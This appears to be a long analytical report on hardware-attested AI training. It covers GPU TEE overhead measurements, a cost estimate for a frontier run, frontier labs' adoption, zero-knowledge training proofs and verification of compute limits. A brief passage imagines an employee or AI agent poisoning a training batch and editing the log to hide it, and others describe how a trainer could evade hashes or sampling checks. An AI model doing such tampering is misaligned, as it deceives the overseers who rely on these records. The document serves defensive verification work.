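Guo and colleagues trained small language models in confidential virtual machines that each had one H100 and exchanged updates once per round. They measured slowdowns of only 1% and 4%. When several GPUs work together on every step, they usually use data-parallel training, in which each GPU has a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that all the copies receive the same update.

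Suppose GPU A has the gradients 6 and 2 for two weights, and GPU B has 4 and 7. B sends its 4 to A, which adds it to 6 and gets 10. A sends its 2 to B, which adds it to 7 and gets 9. They then send each other these totals and divide by two, so both have the averages 5 and 4.5. Each GPU sends two messages and receives two, so in confidential mode it performs two encryptions and two decryptions. With n GPUs arranged in a ring, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) of these operations every time the gradients are averaged.

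*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that running distributed training in GPU trusted execution environments (TEEs) could make it many times slower. PyTorch normally sends gradients in small groups as soon as they are ready, so that communication overlaps with computation. For GPT-2-XL, this meant 142 exchanges per training step. With four GPUs, each GPU had to perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per step.

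| Training test | GPUs | Time per step compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six models | 4, with emulated encryption | 8.68 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | 4, with emulated encryption | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL with larger groups of gradients | 4, with emulated encryption | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-parameter model in bf16 | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
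| Asad and Grunseid, mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41-billion-parameter model in FP8 | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |

Asad and Grunseid's results are a much better guide to current hardware than those of Lee and colleagues. NVIDIA had not released the drivers that Lee's team needed, so the team wrote its own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. They checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, but with only one GPU, so they could not test the speed of encryption between GPUs. They also trained GPT-2-XL on a single example per GPU at each step, so there was little computation relative to communication. NVIDIA now offers a protected mode for machines with eight Hopper GPUs, but nobody appears to have published training times for it.

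The slowdown also depends on how a lab divides the model among its GPUs. Lee and colleagues measured a 21% slowdown on two GPUs with fully sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model. Data-parallel training on two GPUs took 1.62 times as long, even after they enlarged the groups of gradients.

Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's own encryption and compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result. They attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. This seems plausible for the two runs in bf16, a format that stores each number in two bytes.

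Asad and Grunseid's explanation, that communication takes up more of a shorter step, does not fit the run in FP8, which stores each number in one byte. Even without protection, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for bf16. They also found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by at most about 18%, so a step made up entirely of communication would take about 22% longer, which is less than the 24% they measured. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the delay on small transfers, which was about four times as long in confidential mode. A frontier lab that trains in FP8 should therefore not assume a slowdown of 10% to 13%.

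### Traffic between machines

A frontier run needs thousands of machines that exchange gradients at every step. VerifiableFL's machines exchanged updates only once per round, and nobody appears to have published measurements of confidential GPU machines doing so at every step. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks the network card's usual direct access to GPU memory, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. They measured 3.5 GB per second between CPU and GPU in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, so adding cores does not help.

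Lee and colleagues also expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training spreads beyond one machine. Their warning about small transfers overstates the slowdown within a machine, but it probably applies between machines. Asad and Grunseid found that each small transfer between machines was delayed by 3 to 6 microseconds, regardless of its size.

NVIDIA's rack-scale systems let more GPUs exchange protected data quickly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, offers "near-unencrypted performance" across the whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls it the first platform to extend NVIDIA's confidential mode to an entire rack, with encryption on every connection between its chips. There is no known independent training benchmark to check NVIDIA's performance claim.

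A run with 16,000 GPUs would still fill 222 of these racks, which would have to exchange gradients over a network. On Asad and Grunseid's B200s, data would reach the network at only 10 GB per second, limiting the benefit of a faster network. TDISP, the standard that VerifiableFL's 2024 design required, would let hardware protect the path between the GPU and the network card. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, expects TDISP to solve the problem once Linux and other software support it.

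A talk at CC Summit (2026) on NVIDIA's plans for confidential computing across several machines called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one trusted system. An auditor of a frontier run would need evidence that each rack was genuine and that the racks were connected only to one another.

### An estimate for one trillion parameters

The following estimate is calculated, not measured. It assumes a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained for 100,000 steps on 2,000 machines with eight GPUs each. Labs rarely publish step times, so it also assumes 20 seconds per step, for a run of about 23 days. If steps took 40 seconds, the same extra time would be half as large a percentage of the run.

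The rates for hashing, signing and auditing come from Guo and colleagues' tests of VerifiableFL. The weights take up 2 TB at two bytes each. One process hashed 1 GB in 687 milliseconds, so it would need about 23 minutes to hash all the weights. If each machine hashes a different 1 GB, hashing takes about 0.7 seconds per step.

The record must also include the optimizer state, since otherwise the trainer could reset it between steps. A common setup with the Adam optimizer stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages per weight, at four bytes each. That adds 12 TB, which brings each machine's share to 7 GB and the hashing time to 4.8 seconds, or 24% of a step. The batch adds only 0.1 MB per machine, even with 50 million tokens at four bytes each.

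Signing is negligible. All the machines can sign at once, and each signature takes about 4 milliseconds, or 0.02% of a step.

One record per machine per step comes to 200 million records. In Guo and colleagues' largest audit, with 100 data providers and 1,000 rounds, the records took up 162 MB, and an ordinary four-core machine checked the signatures in 17.4 seconds. If each provider in that audit had one record per round, a frontier run would produce about 320 GB of records, and the same machine would need about 10 hours to check the signatures and another hour to build the graph. If each provider had two records per round, the storage and checking time would be halved. In either case, a hundred such machines could finish in minutes.

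None of the experiments measured the cost of writing these records to a ledger. Publishing every record separately would require 100 entries per second for 23 days.

Traffic between machines could add far more time than the signatures. Suppose the lab keeps 125 copies of the model, each spread over 16 machines. Each GPU then handles 15.6 GB of gradients, and to average them with the other copies it has to send about 31 GB and receive the same amount. The table shows how long the sending takes at the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured between CPU and GPU.

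| Speed | Time to send 31 GB |
|---|---|
| 51.6 GB per second, without protection | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 GB per second, in confidential mode | 3.1 seconds |
| 3.5 GB per second, in confidential mode | 8.9 seconds |

Some of this time would overlap with computation, so the step might lengthen by less than 3 to 9 seconds. But the delay would be worse if sending and receiving compete for the same CPU core.

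Even without this delay, confidential mode would add about a million GPU-hours to the run's roughly 8.9 million, based on the 11% to 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured within one machine. Checking all the signatures would take 10 hours on a four-core machine.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest change is to hash less often. If each machine hashes its share and signs a record once every 100 steps, the average overhead per step and the number of records both fall by a factor of 100. Each record would cover about 33 minutes of training, compared with about 14 minutes in VerifiableFL's largest experiment. The code measurement would be the only evidence of what happened between records.

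Another option is to hash only a fingerprint of the weights, as Training Witnesses does. A 1% fingerprint would reduce each machine's 1 GB of weights to 10 MB. This saves little, because Training Witnesses still hashes the whole optimizer state, which is six times as large as the weights. Fingerprinting the state as well would make the hashing time negligible, but a trainer could then alter the state in ways that leave its fingerprint unchanged.

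| Method | Average hashing time per step | Records | Storage | Time to check signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash weights and state at every step | 4.8 seconds | 200 million | 320 GB | 10 hours |
| Hash weights and state every 100 steps | 0.05 seconds | 2 million | 3.2 GB | 6 minutes |
| Fingerprint weights and hash state at every step | 4.1 seconds | 200 million | 320 GB | 10 hours |
| Fingerprint weights and state at every step | 0.05 seconds | 200 million | 320 GB | 10 hours |

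A lab could also keep full hashes at every step by having each machine copy its 7 GB out of the GPUs and hash the copy while the next step runs. With eight GPUs sending at once, the copy would take between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds at the speeds above. Hashing would take 4.8 seconds on one CPU core or 0.6 seconds on eight, well within a 20-second step. The signed record would arrive slightly late, which should not matter to an auditor.

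The ledger needs far fewer entries if the lab groups records into Merkle trees and publishes only their roots. Publishing one root per step would reduce 200 million entries to 100,000. Publishing one per 1,000 steps would reduce them to 100, and the lab could still use 21 hashes to prove that any given record was included. But the lab could also discard and repeat up to five and a half hours of training before publishing a root.

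With background hashing and one root per step, keeping the records would probably slow the run by around 1%. Nearly all the remaining overhead would come from confidential mode.

### The assumptions that matter most

The estimate depends mostly on how fast data can move between machines. If TDISP or a similar technology lets GPUs exchange protected data at nearly full speed, the total slowdown might stay close to the 10% to 13% measured on one machine. Without it, the slowdown could be several times larger, and a lab would probably have to change how it divides the model among its GPUs.

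The hashing figure assumes that each machine hashes a different part of the model. In the example with 125 copies, every machine holds 125 GB of weights but hashes only 1 GB. If somebody altered the other 124 GB on one machine, that machine would compute false gradients, and the cause would not be visible in the hashes. Hashing all 125 GB would take one process 86 seconds per step. Without hashing all the weights on every machine, the auditor has to trust that the attested program keeps the copies identical.

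The estimate also leaves out hashes of the gradients that machines send one another, although VerifiableFL's auditor uses such hashes to link records. In a frontier run, each machine would receive about 250 GB of gradients per step, and one process would need nearly three minutes to hash them. The practical alternative is to rely on encrypted connections between attested machines, but that would bring back the exposed keys that exclaves are meant to remove.

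No experiment comes close to testing these assumptions. The largest run with a record of every step, reported in Training Witnesses, used a model with 2.02 billion parameters, two GPUs and signatures made by software. The estimate applies to a model about 500 times as large on 8,000 times as many GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start or attest confidential machines. That time would matter in a long run because machines fail, and each replacement would have to attest itself, load a saved copy of the model and continue the existing chain of records.

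The estimate also does not include any check on what the GPUs execute. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, explain in *WarpGuard* (2026) that existing GPU attestation covers only the code loaded at the start. An attacker who exploits a bug in the CPU's program could make it launch a different approved GPU program, or the right one with the wrong settings. WarpGuard records each launch and traces the path the GPU takes through its code. The team reports moderate overheads, but tested WarpGuard on a small Jetson computer intended for robots, running models that were already trained.

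## Adoption at frontier labs and the reasons for and against it

There is no public evidence that any frontier lab attests the training of its main models or publishes a signed record of how it made them. Cost explains only part of this, since Google, Meta and Apple already pay for trusted execution environments and public logs when their models answer users' queries.

### What each lab has disclosed

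Anthropic publishes a list of security and safety goals with target dates. The version of 19 October 2026 does not mention attested training or a public lineage record (Anthropic, 2026). The most similar goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development and to search them with AI for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI models. One purpose is to ensure that nobody has manipulated the training. These records could contain much the same information as a lineage record, but they are for Anthropic's own use, and the goal does not call for hardware signatures. Anthropic removes some details from the public list, so it may have unpublished plans.

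Anthropic has considered something closer to attested training. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its candidate projects in February 2026 included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April, it had instead started a small-scale trial of extreme security measures and a project that led to a prototype for checking whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the pieces of text that go into and out of its models), and the signatures have already exposed one harmless fault. These signatures cover what a finished model produces and don't show how Anthropic trained it.

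OpenAI has shown interest in trusted hardware, mainly for security. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that the company has called for AI chips that can prove their identity cryptographically and for weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded. Its hardware chief has asked for secure execution paths in chips and telemetry that detects abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* refers to "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". Chips with these features might also be able to attest training, but protecting weights is a different purpose from recording how OpenAI made them.

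| Lab | Attested training of a main model | Published lineage record | Closest known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no public evidence | no public evidence | internal records of AI development, planned for January 2027 |
| OpenAI | none known | none known | calls for trusted hardware to protect weights |
| Google DeepMind | none known | none known | Google's attested training of small Gboard models |
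| Meta | none known | none known | attested answers to WhatsApp users' queries |
| xAI | none known | none known | none known |

"None known" is a weaker finding than "no public evidence". Anthropic's list of goals does not include a plan to attest training, though such a plan would naturally appear there. The evidence on OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly concerns chips, small models or users' queries, and does not rule out plans for their main models. xAI's position is unclear.

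### Why companies attest inference

When a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of messages, the phone checks the measurements of a TEE at Meta against a ledger that another company keeps. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone opens an encrypted connection only to software that passes this check. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* adds that running only approved code lets the company enforce limits on how it uses the data. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, names Cloudflare as the keeper of the ledger, which covers TEE images and hashes of prompts for the language model. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help to rewrite the ledger, whereas a trainer using Intel's log service can run the log itself.

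Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for phone users on the company's own TPU accelerators. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before they handle any queries, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). In the first version, though, the servers checked one another against reference values that Google kept internally. Google had an outside auditor review the design and promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later version.

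Apple has extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and Apple promises to publish every program for inspection. The ledger and the published programs let outsiders check both the machines and the software, which would be useful for training too.

All three companies want to process information that people might hesitate to send to a server. Google's examples are encrypted messages and the contents of a phone's screen. Companies used to process such data on the phone, but the largest models need a data centre, so Google has to persuade users that nobody there can read it. Private clouds also protect the provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a subpoena cannot force a company to hand over queries it cannot read, and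 that the same protection makes a model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gives user privacy and weight security as the company's two main reasons for studying TEEs, though it calls the work early research.

The phone sends nothing if the check fails, which gives users some power over the company. A customer who doubts a lab's account of its training has no such automatic check and can only refuse to buy the model. Attesting inference is also simpler, because the log needs an entry for each version of the software, not for each reply. These services therefore avoid most of the record-keeping that attested training would require.

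### Demand from law and customers

No lab is known to have publicly explained why it leaves its training unattested. The likely reasons are mostly ones that researchers have suggested or that can be inferred from the labs' practices.

| Reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| No law or customer requires proof | researchers' argument about the law; inference about customers |
| Scale and cost | researchers' argument |
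| Custom accelerators | stated by Anthropic, about inference |
| Changing code | inference |
| Secrecy of data and methods | inference |
| A signature says little about safety | researchers' argument |
| The lab owns the machines | researchers' argument |

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that enforcement depends on developers reporting their own totals. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also relied on self-reporting. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets.

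Self-reporting is less of a problem for the largest models. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold, so a regulator does not need exact proof of the compute used to classify it. Proof would matter more for a model just below the threshold, or for a rule about which data a lab may use.

Customers of frontier labs seem to care more about what happens to their own data than about signed training records. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* describes similar plans at Anthropic and OpenAI to let customers keep data on infrastructure they control while automated safeguards monitor it. An Anthropic employee said the company had been working on this with more than 100 customers. There is no comparable evidence of customers asking for signed training records.

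Companies that want such records have few products to choose from. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists eleven groups of tools and services, mostly general-purpose TEEs and governance software. AICert is the only one listed that was built specifically to certify training, and both RAND and Mithril Security warn against using it in production.

A lab might still want signed records for its own protection. Suppose an employee, or an AI agent with an employee's access, replaces a training batch with poisoned data and edits the training log to hide the change. If the attacker also controls the log, the lab may never notice. With runtime attestation, the hardware would have signed the hash of the poisoned batch, so the edited entry would not match. Anthropic already wants records that reveal this kind of manipulation, which makes internal security a more plausible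 first reason for adoption than customer demand.

### Scale, custom chips and changing code

Clusters of AI chips need more than the TEEs built for ordinary processors. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists the main technical needs as efficient remote attestation and key management, secure connections between chips, and memory protection for the chips. Traffic between racks could still slow a frontier run severely, and nobody has shown that attestation works at that scale. A lab could start with fine-tuning jobs that fit on a few machines, although this would leave the original training unattested.

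Anthropic wrote in 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners*. If Anthropic trained on all three, it would need a way to attest each type, and its auditor would have to trust several manufacturers.

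Private AI Compute shows that a company can add custom chips to an attested service, which is good evidence against the claim that custom chips make attestation impractical. Google blocks staff from opening a command line on the TPU machines, allows only attested programs to run, and uses its Titan security chip to check each machine's software. Google describes the protection as comparable to a typical TEE. But Google designs both the TPU and the Titan chip and operates the machines, so the chips' signatures would not reassure a rival that distrusts Google.

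Frequent code changes are another obstacle, because engineers may fix bugs or change settings during a long run, and an auditor cannot approve every change in advance without delaying the work. Anthropic's design for inference keeps most of the frequently changing code outside the trusted part. A small loader program decrypts the data and sends it to the accelerator, and accepts only programs that Anthropic's secure build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed them.

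A training system could copy some of this, but the auditor would still need to know which training program ran. If engineers fixed a bug between steps 1 and 2 of the single-weight run, a system that accepts only the original program would reject step 2. A more practical system would accept the new program and put its hash in record 2, so the auditor could ask for the code later. Training could then continue, but the auditor might have to review hundreds of changes.

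### Secrecy of data and methods

Labs disclose little about their data even in ordinary documents. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored zero for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training. A lab unwilling to describe its data in words would presumably hesitate to publish a detailed record of it, though no lab has publicly rejected attestation for this reason.

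The standard reply is selective disclosure, in which a lab can publish only hashes of its dataset and training method, then prove particular facts about them later. PAL*M does this one question at a time.

An ordinary Merkle tree gives a short proof that a document is in the dataset, but a copyright owner usually wants to know that a book is not in it. To prove that, the lab would need a sorted tree that exposes gaps, a program inside a TEE that searches the data, or a zero-knowledge proof. Even then, an exact search would miss a paraphrase, as in Training Witnesses.

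Publishing a root hash of its training data also creates a legal risk for a lab. If a court orders the lab to produce the data, the hash would expose any attempt to hand over a different dataset. Selective disclosure protects trade secrets but doesn't remove this risk, so a cautious company may still avoid making the record.

### What a signature adds to safety

A lab can follow its declared procedure, with the hardware signing every step, and still train a dangerous model. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, go further and argue that TEEs alone cannot establish which data a trainer used or whether the updates followed the rules. That is true of static attestation but too strong for systems such as PAL*M, which hash the data during training.

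A training record can make a safety test more credible, though it cannot establish that the model is safe. It can help show that the lab deployed the model it tested and did not train that model on the test questions.

Anthropic's experience suggests that such checks can have some value inside a lab. Signing the token traffic uncovered a fault, although one harmless fault is weak evidence. Anthropic also reviewed a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards for conflicts with the rules it sets for Claude's behaviour, but it stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. A lab that already signs text as it moves between systems may find it easier to justify signing training records as well.

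### Machines that the lab owns

TEEs have known weaknesses against an owner with physical access, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the threats its protection does not cover. These weaknesses are a serious problem if the public suspects the lab itself, but they matter little to a lab that wants to catch misconduct by staff who cannot tamper with the machines.

One response is to build better chips. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed adding a mechanism to AI accelerators that could check compliance with agreed rules and report on it without revealing private information. The design would be open to inspection and resist tampering, even by a state. Such a chip would answer the objection well if someone could build it, but the report described only a proposal.

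Another response is to let a third party hold the hardware, as AICert's users do when they rely on Microsoft. Anthropic could do the same with the machines it rents, but not all its suppliers are disinterested, since Google both supplies it with chips and competes with it. Anthropic is now also building its own data centres, so it may have more physical control over its machines in future.

Apple reduces its dependence on any one supplier by requiring at least two independent vendors' roots of trust for components that could leak users' data. A training system could do the same for its signing hardware, so that an attacker who learned one manufacturer's secret could not forge the whole attestation. But the lab would still possess both chips, so this helps more against a dishonest manufacturer than against a determined lab.

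### Documents, auditors and embedded evaluators

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training and testing for regulators, and to publish a summary of the training content. A written description can include the lab's reasons for choosing its data, which a list of hashes cannot, but a regulator who receives only a description cannot easily check it. Requiring the lab to include a Merkle root of the dataset and the hash of the final model would add little work and make later changes to the lab's account easier to detect.

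External auditors can examine the system that the documents describe. NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's message-summary service, and a similar firm could inspect training code, interview engineers and compare the records with the cluster's job list. However, an audit covers a limited period, and the company usually decides what the auditor sees. With hardware signatures, the auditor could review a program once and then check that later runs used the same version.

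In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them deeper access than outside evaluators usually have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the promise, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

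An embedded evaluator might notice an abandoned run, ask why engineers changed the data and see results that the lab never published, none of which a hardware signature can do. But no person can check billions of GPU operations, and the public has to trust the evaluator's account. If a lab used both methods, the evaluator could confirm that every large job on the cluster has a ledger entry, while the hardware recorded what each job did. This would help expose unrecorded runs, which a signed chain cannot reveal by itself.

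### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but existing methods are far too slow for a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the proofs would multiply the cost of such a run by about 500,000. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds of proof work for each LoRA fine-tuning step, so 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours. Verification takes less than a fifth of a second.

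Inference has the same problem to a lesser degree. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that zero-knowledge proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, while confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software. FlashProve's overhead is lower, but still far above a TEE's.

The 2026 proposal aims for an overhead below 10% by producing proofs only for selected parts of a run. For the single-weight model, it would work as follows:

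1. Before training, the lab publishes a hash that covers its private training procedure, the starting weight 10 and the dataset 4, 3, 2.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of the intermediate results in an unbroken chain.
3. The auditor chooses step 2. The lab reloads the weight 7 and the optimizer state 6, repeats the calculation and proves that batch 3 gives a weight of 3.5.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the published hashes, without seeing the numbers or the training procedure.

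A dishonest lab could publish hashes for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore places a device on the network to hash the messages that pass between training machines. When the lab repeats step 2, it must show that the calculation produces the same messages.

The proof also samples the numbers within a step. If a lab changed 1% of a matrix's entries, checking 4,605 entries at random would miss the change only about once in 10^20 attempts. But the same check would miss a change to one entry in a million 99.5% of the time. Training Witnesses shares this weakness.

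Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million:

| Source of overhead | Estimated share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps | under 0.1% |
| Total | about 2–10% |

The first estimate comes from tests on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs. The hashing estimate assumes better software than the version they describe. That version adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to roughly 3% to 11.5%. The estimate also excludes the overhead from tensor parallelism, a common way to split each layer across GPUs, where repeatable settings can cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They estimate that the auditor's proofs add a further fraction of a percent of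 the training budget.

The target is plausible for one kind of training but far from established. If the design worked, its overhead would be similar to the 11% to 13% measured for confidential mode on one machine. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter at the frontier. Thirteen research problems remain open, and the researchers consider the riskiest to be a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces gradients. They say nobody has demonstrated one for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean with the GPU's ordinary arithmetic, since they also cite proofs for larger models that use simplified numbers.

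One of their two objections to dedicated verification hardware is that a handful of companies own the designs, a serious drawback for an agreement between countries that distrust those companies or their governments. Their proposal reduces this dependence because the auditor does not have to trust the GPU, but it still needs a trusted network device. The version that labs could adopt sooner uses attested network cards, which again require trust in a manufacturer. The stronger version needs an open device that can record traffic at full speed, and building one is still an unsolved problem. A network device also cannot capture messages between GPUs inside a machine, and one suggested remedy is a TEE on the GPU.

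Their second objection is that special verification chips would take six to ten years, whereas they expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. The comparison is uneven because the longer estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, while the shorter one ends at a proof of concept. Ordinary TEEs are also available now, and Google uses them to train Gboard models. The delay is a good argument against waiting for chips that can resist a hostile state, but a much weaker one against using existing TEEs for internal security or for customers who already trust the operator.

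The proposal includes a record of every step and a public ledger, but it replaces hardware signatures on the training computation with zero-knowledge proofs. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

### Limits on the pace of AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on the pace of AI progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic plans to publish policy options by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to. These moves have increased interest in verification but have not yet created firm demand for attested training. The first concrete promise was to admit evaluators, which requires no new chips.

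An enforceable limit could give labs a reason to prove that they have slowed down. A lab that slows down would want evidence that its rivals have too, and it could speed up again if they refused to provide any. Meta has a similar reason to attest its servers when a phone withholds its data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that governments need working verification methods before they negotiate an agreement. They contrast nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which include inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no verification system since it came into force in 1975.

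The evidence would have to answer a different question from a lineage record. For a limit on training compute, their design keeps a running total:

compute used so far = previous total + compute used in this step.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 units and each step uses 400. The total reaches 800 after two steps, and the lab cannot produce a valid proof for a third. But the lab could start a second, undeclared run whose total starts at zero. Enforcing the limit therefore also requires tracking chips, as Shavit proposed. Apple's hardware ledger is a small example of such tracking, but it covers one service and does not show whether Google has other machines.

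A limit on training might also miss much of what Anthropic worries about. It fears that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that governments and safety teams can't respond in time. Those systems do their research through inference, so a lab could stay within its training limit while running many more of them. An auditor tracking the pace of development would need to count the computing used for both training and inference, and a trustworthy total for the whole company would be more useful than a perfect record of one model.
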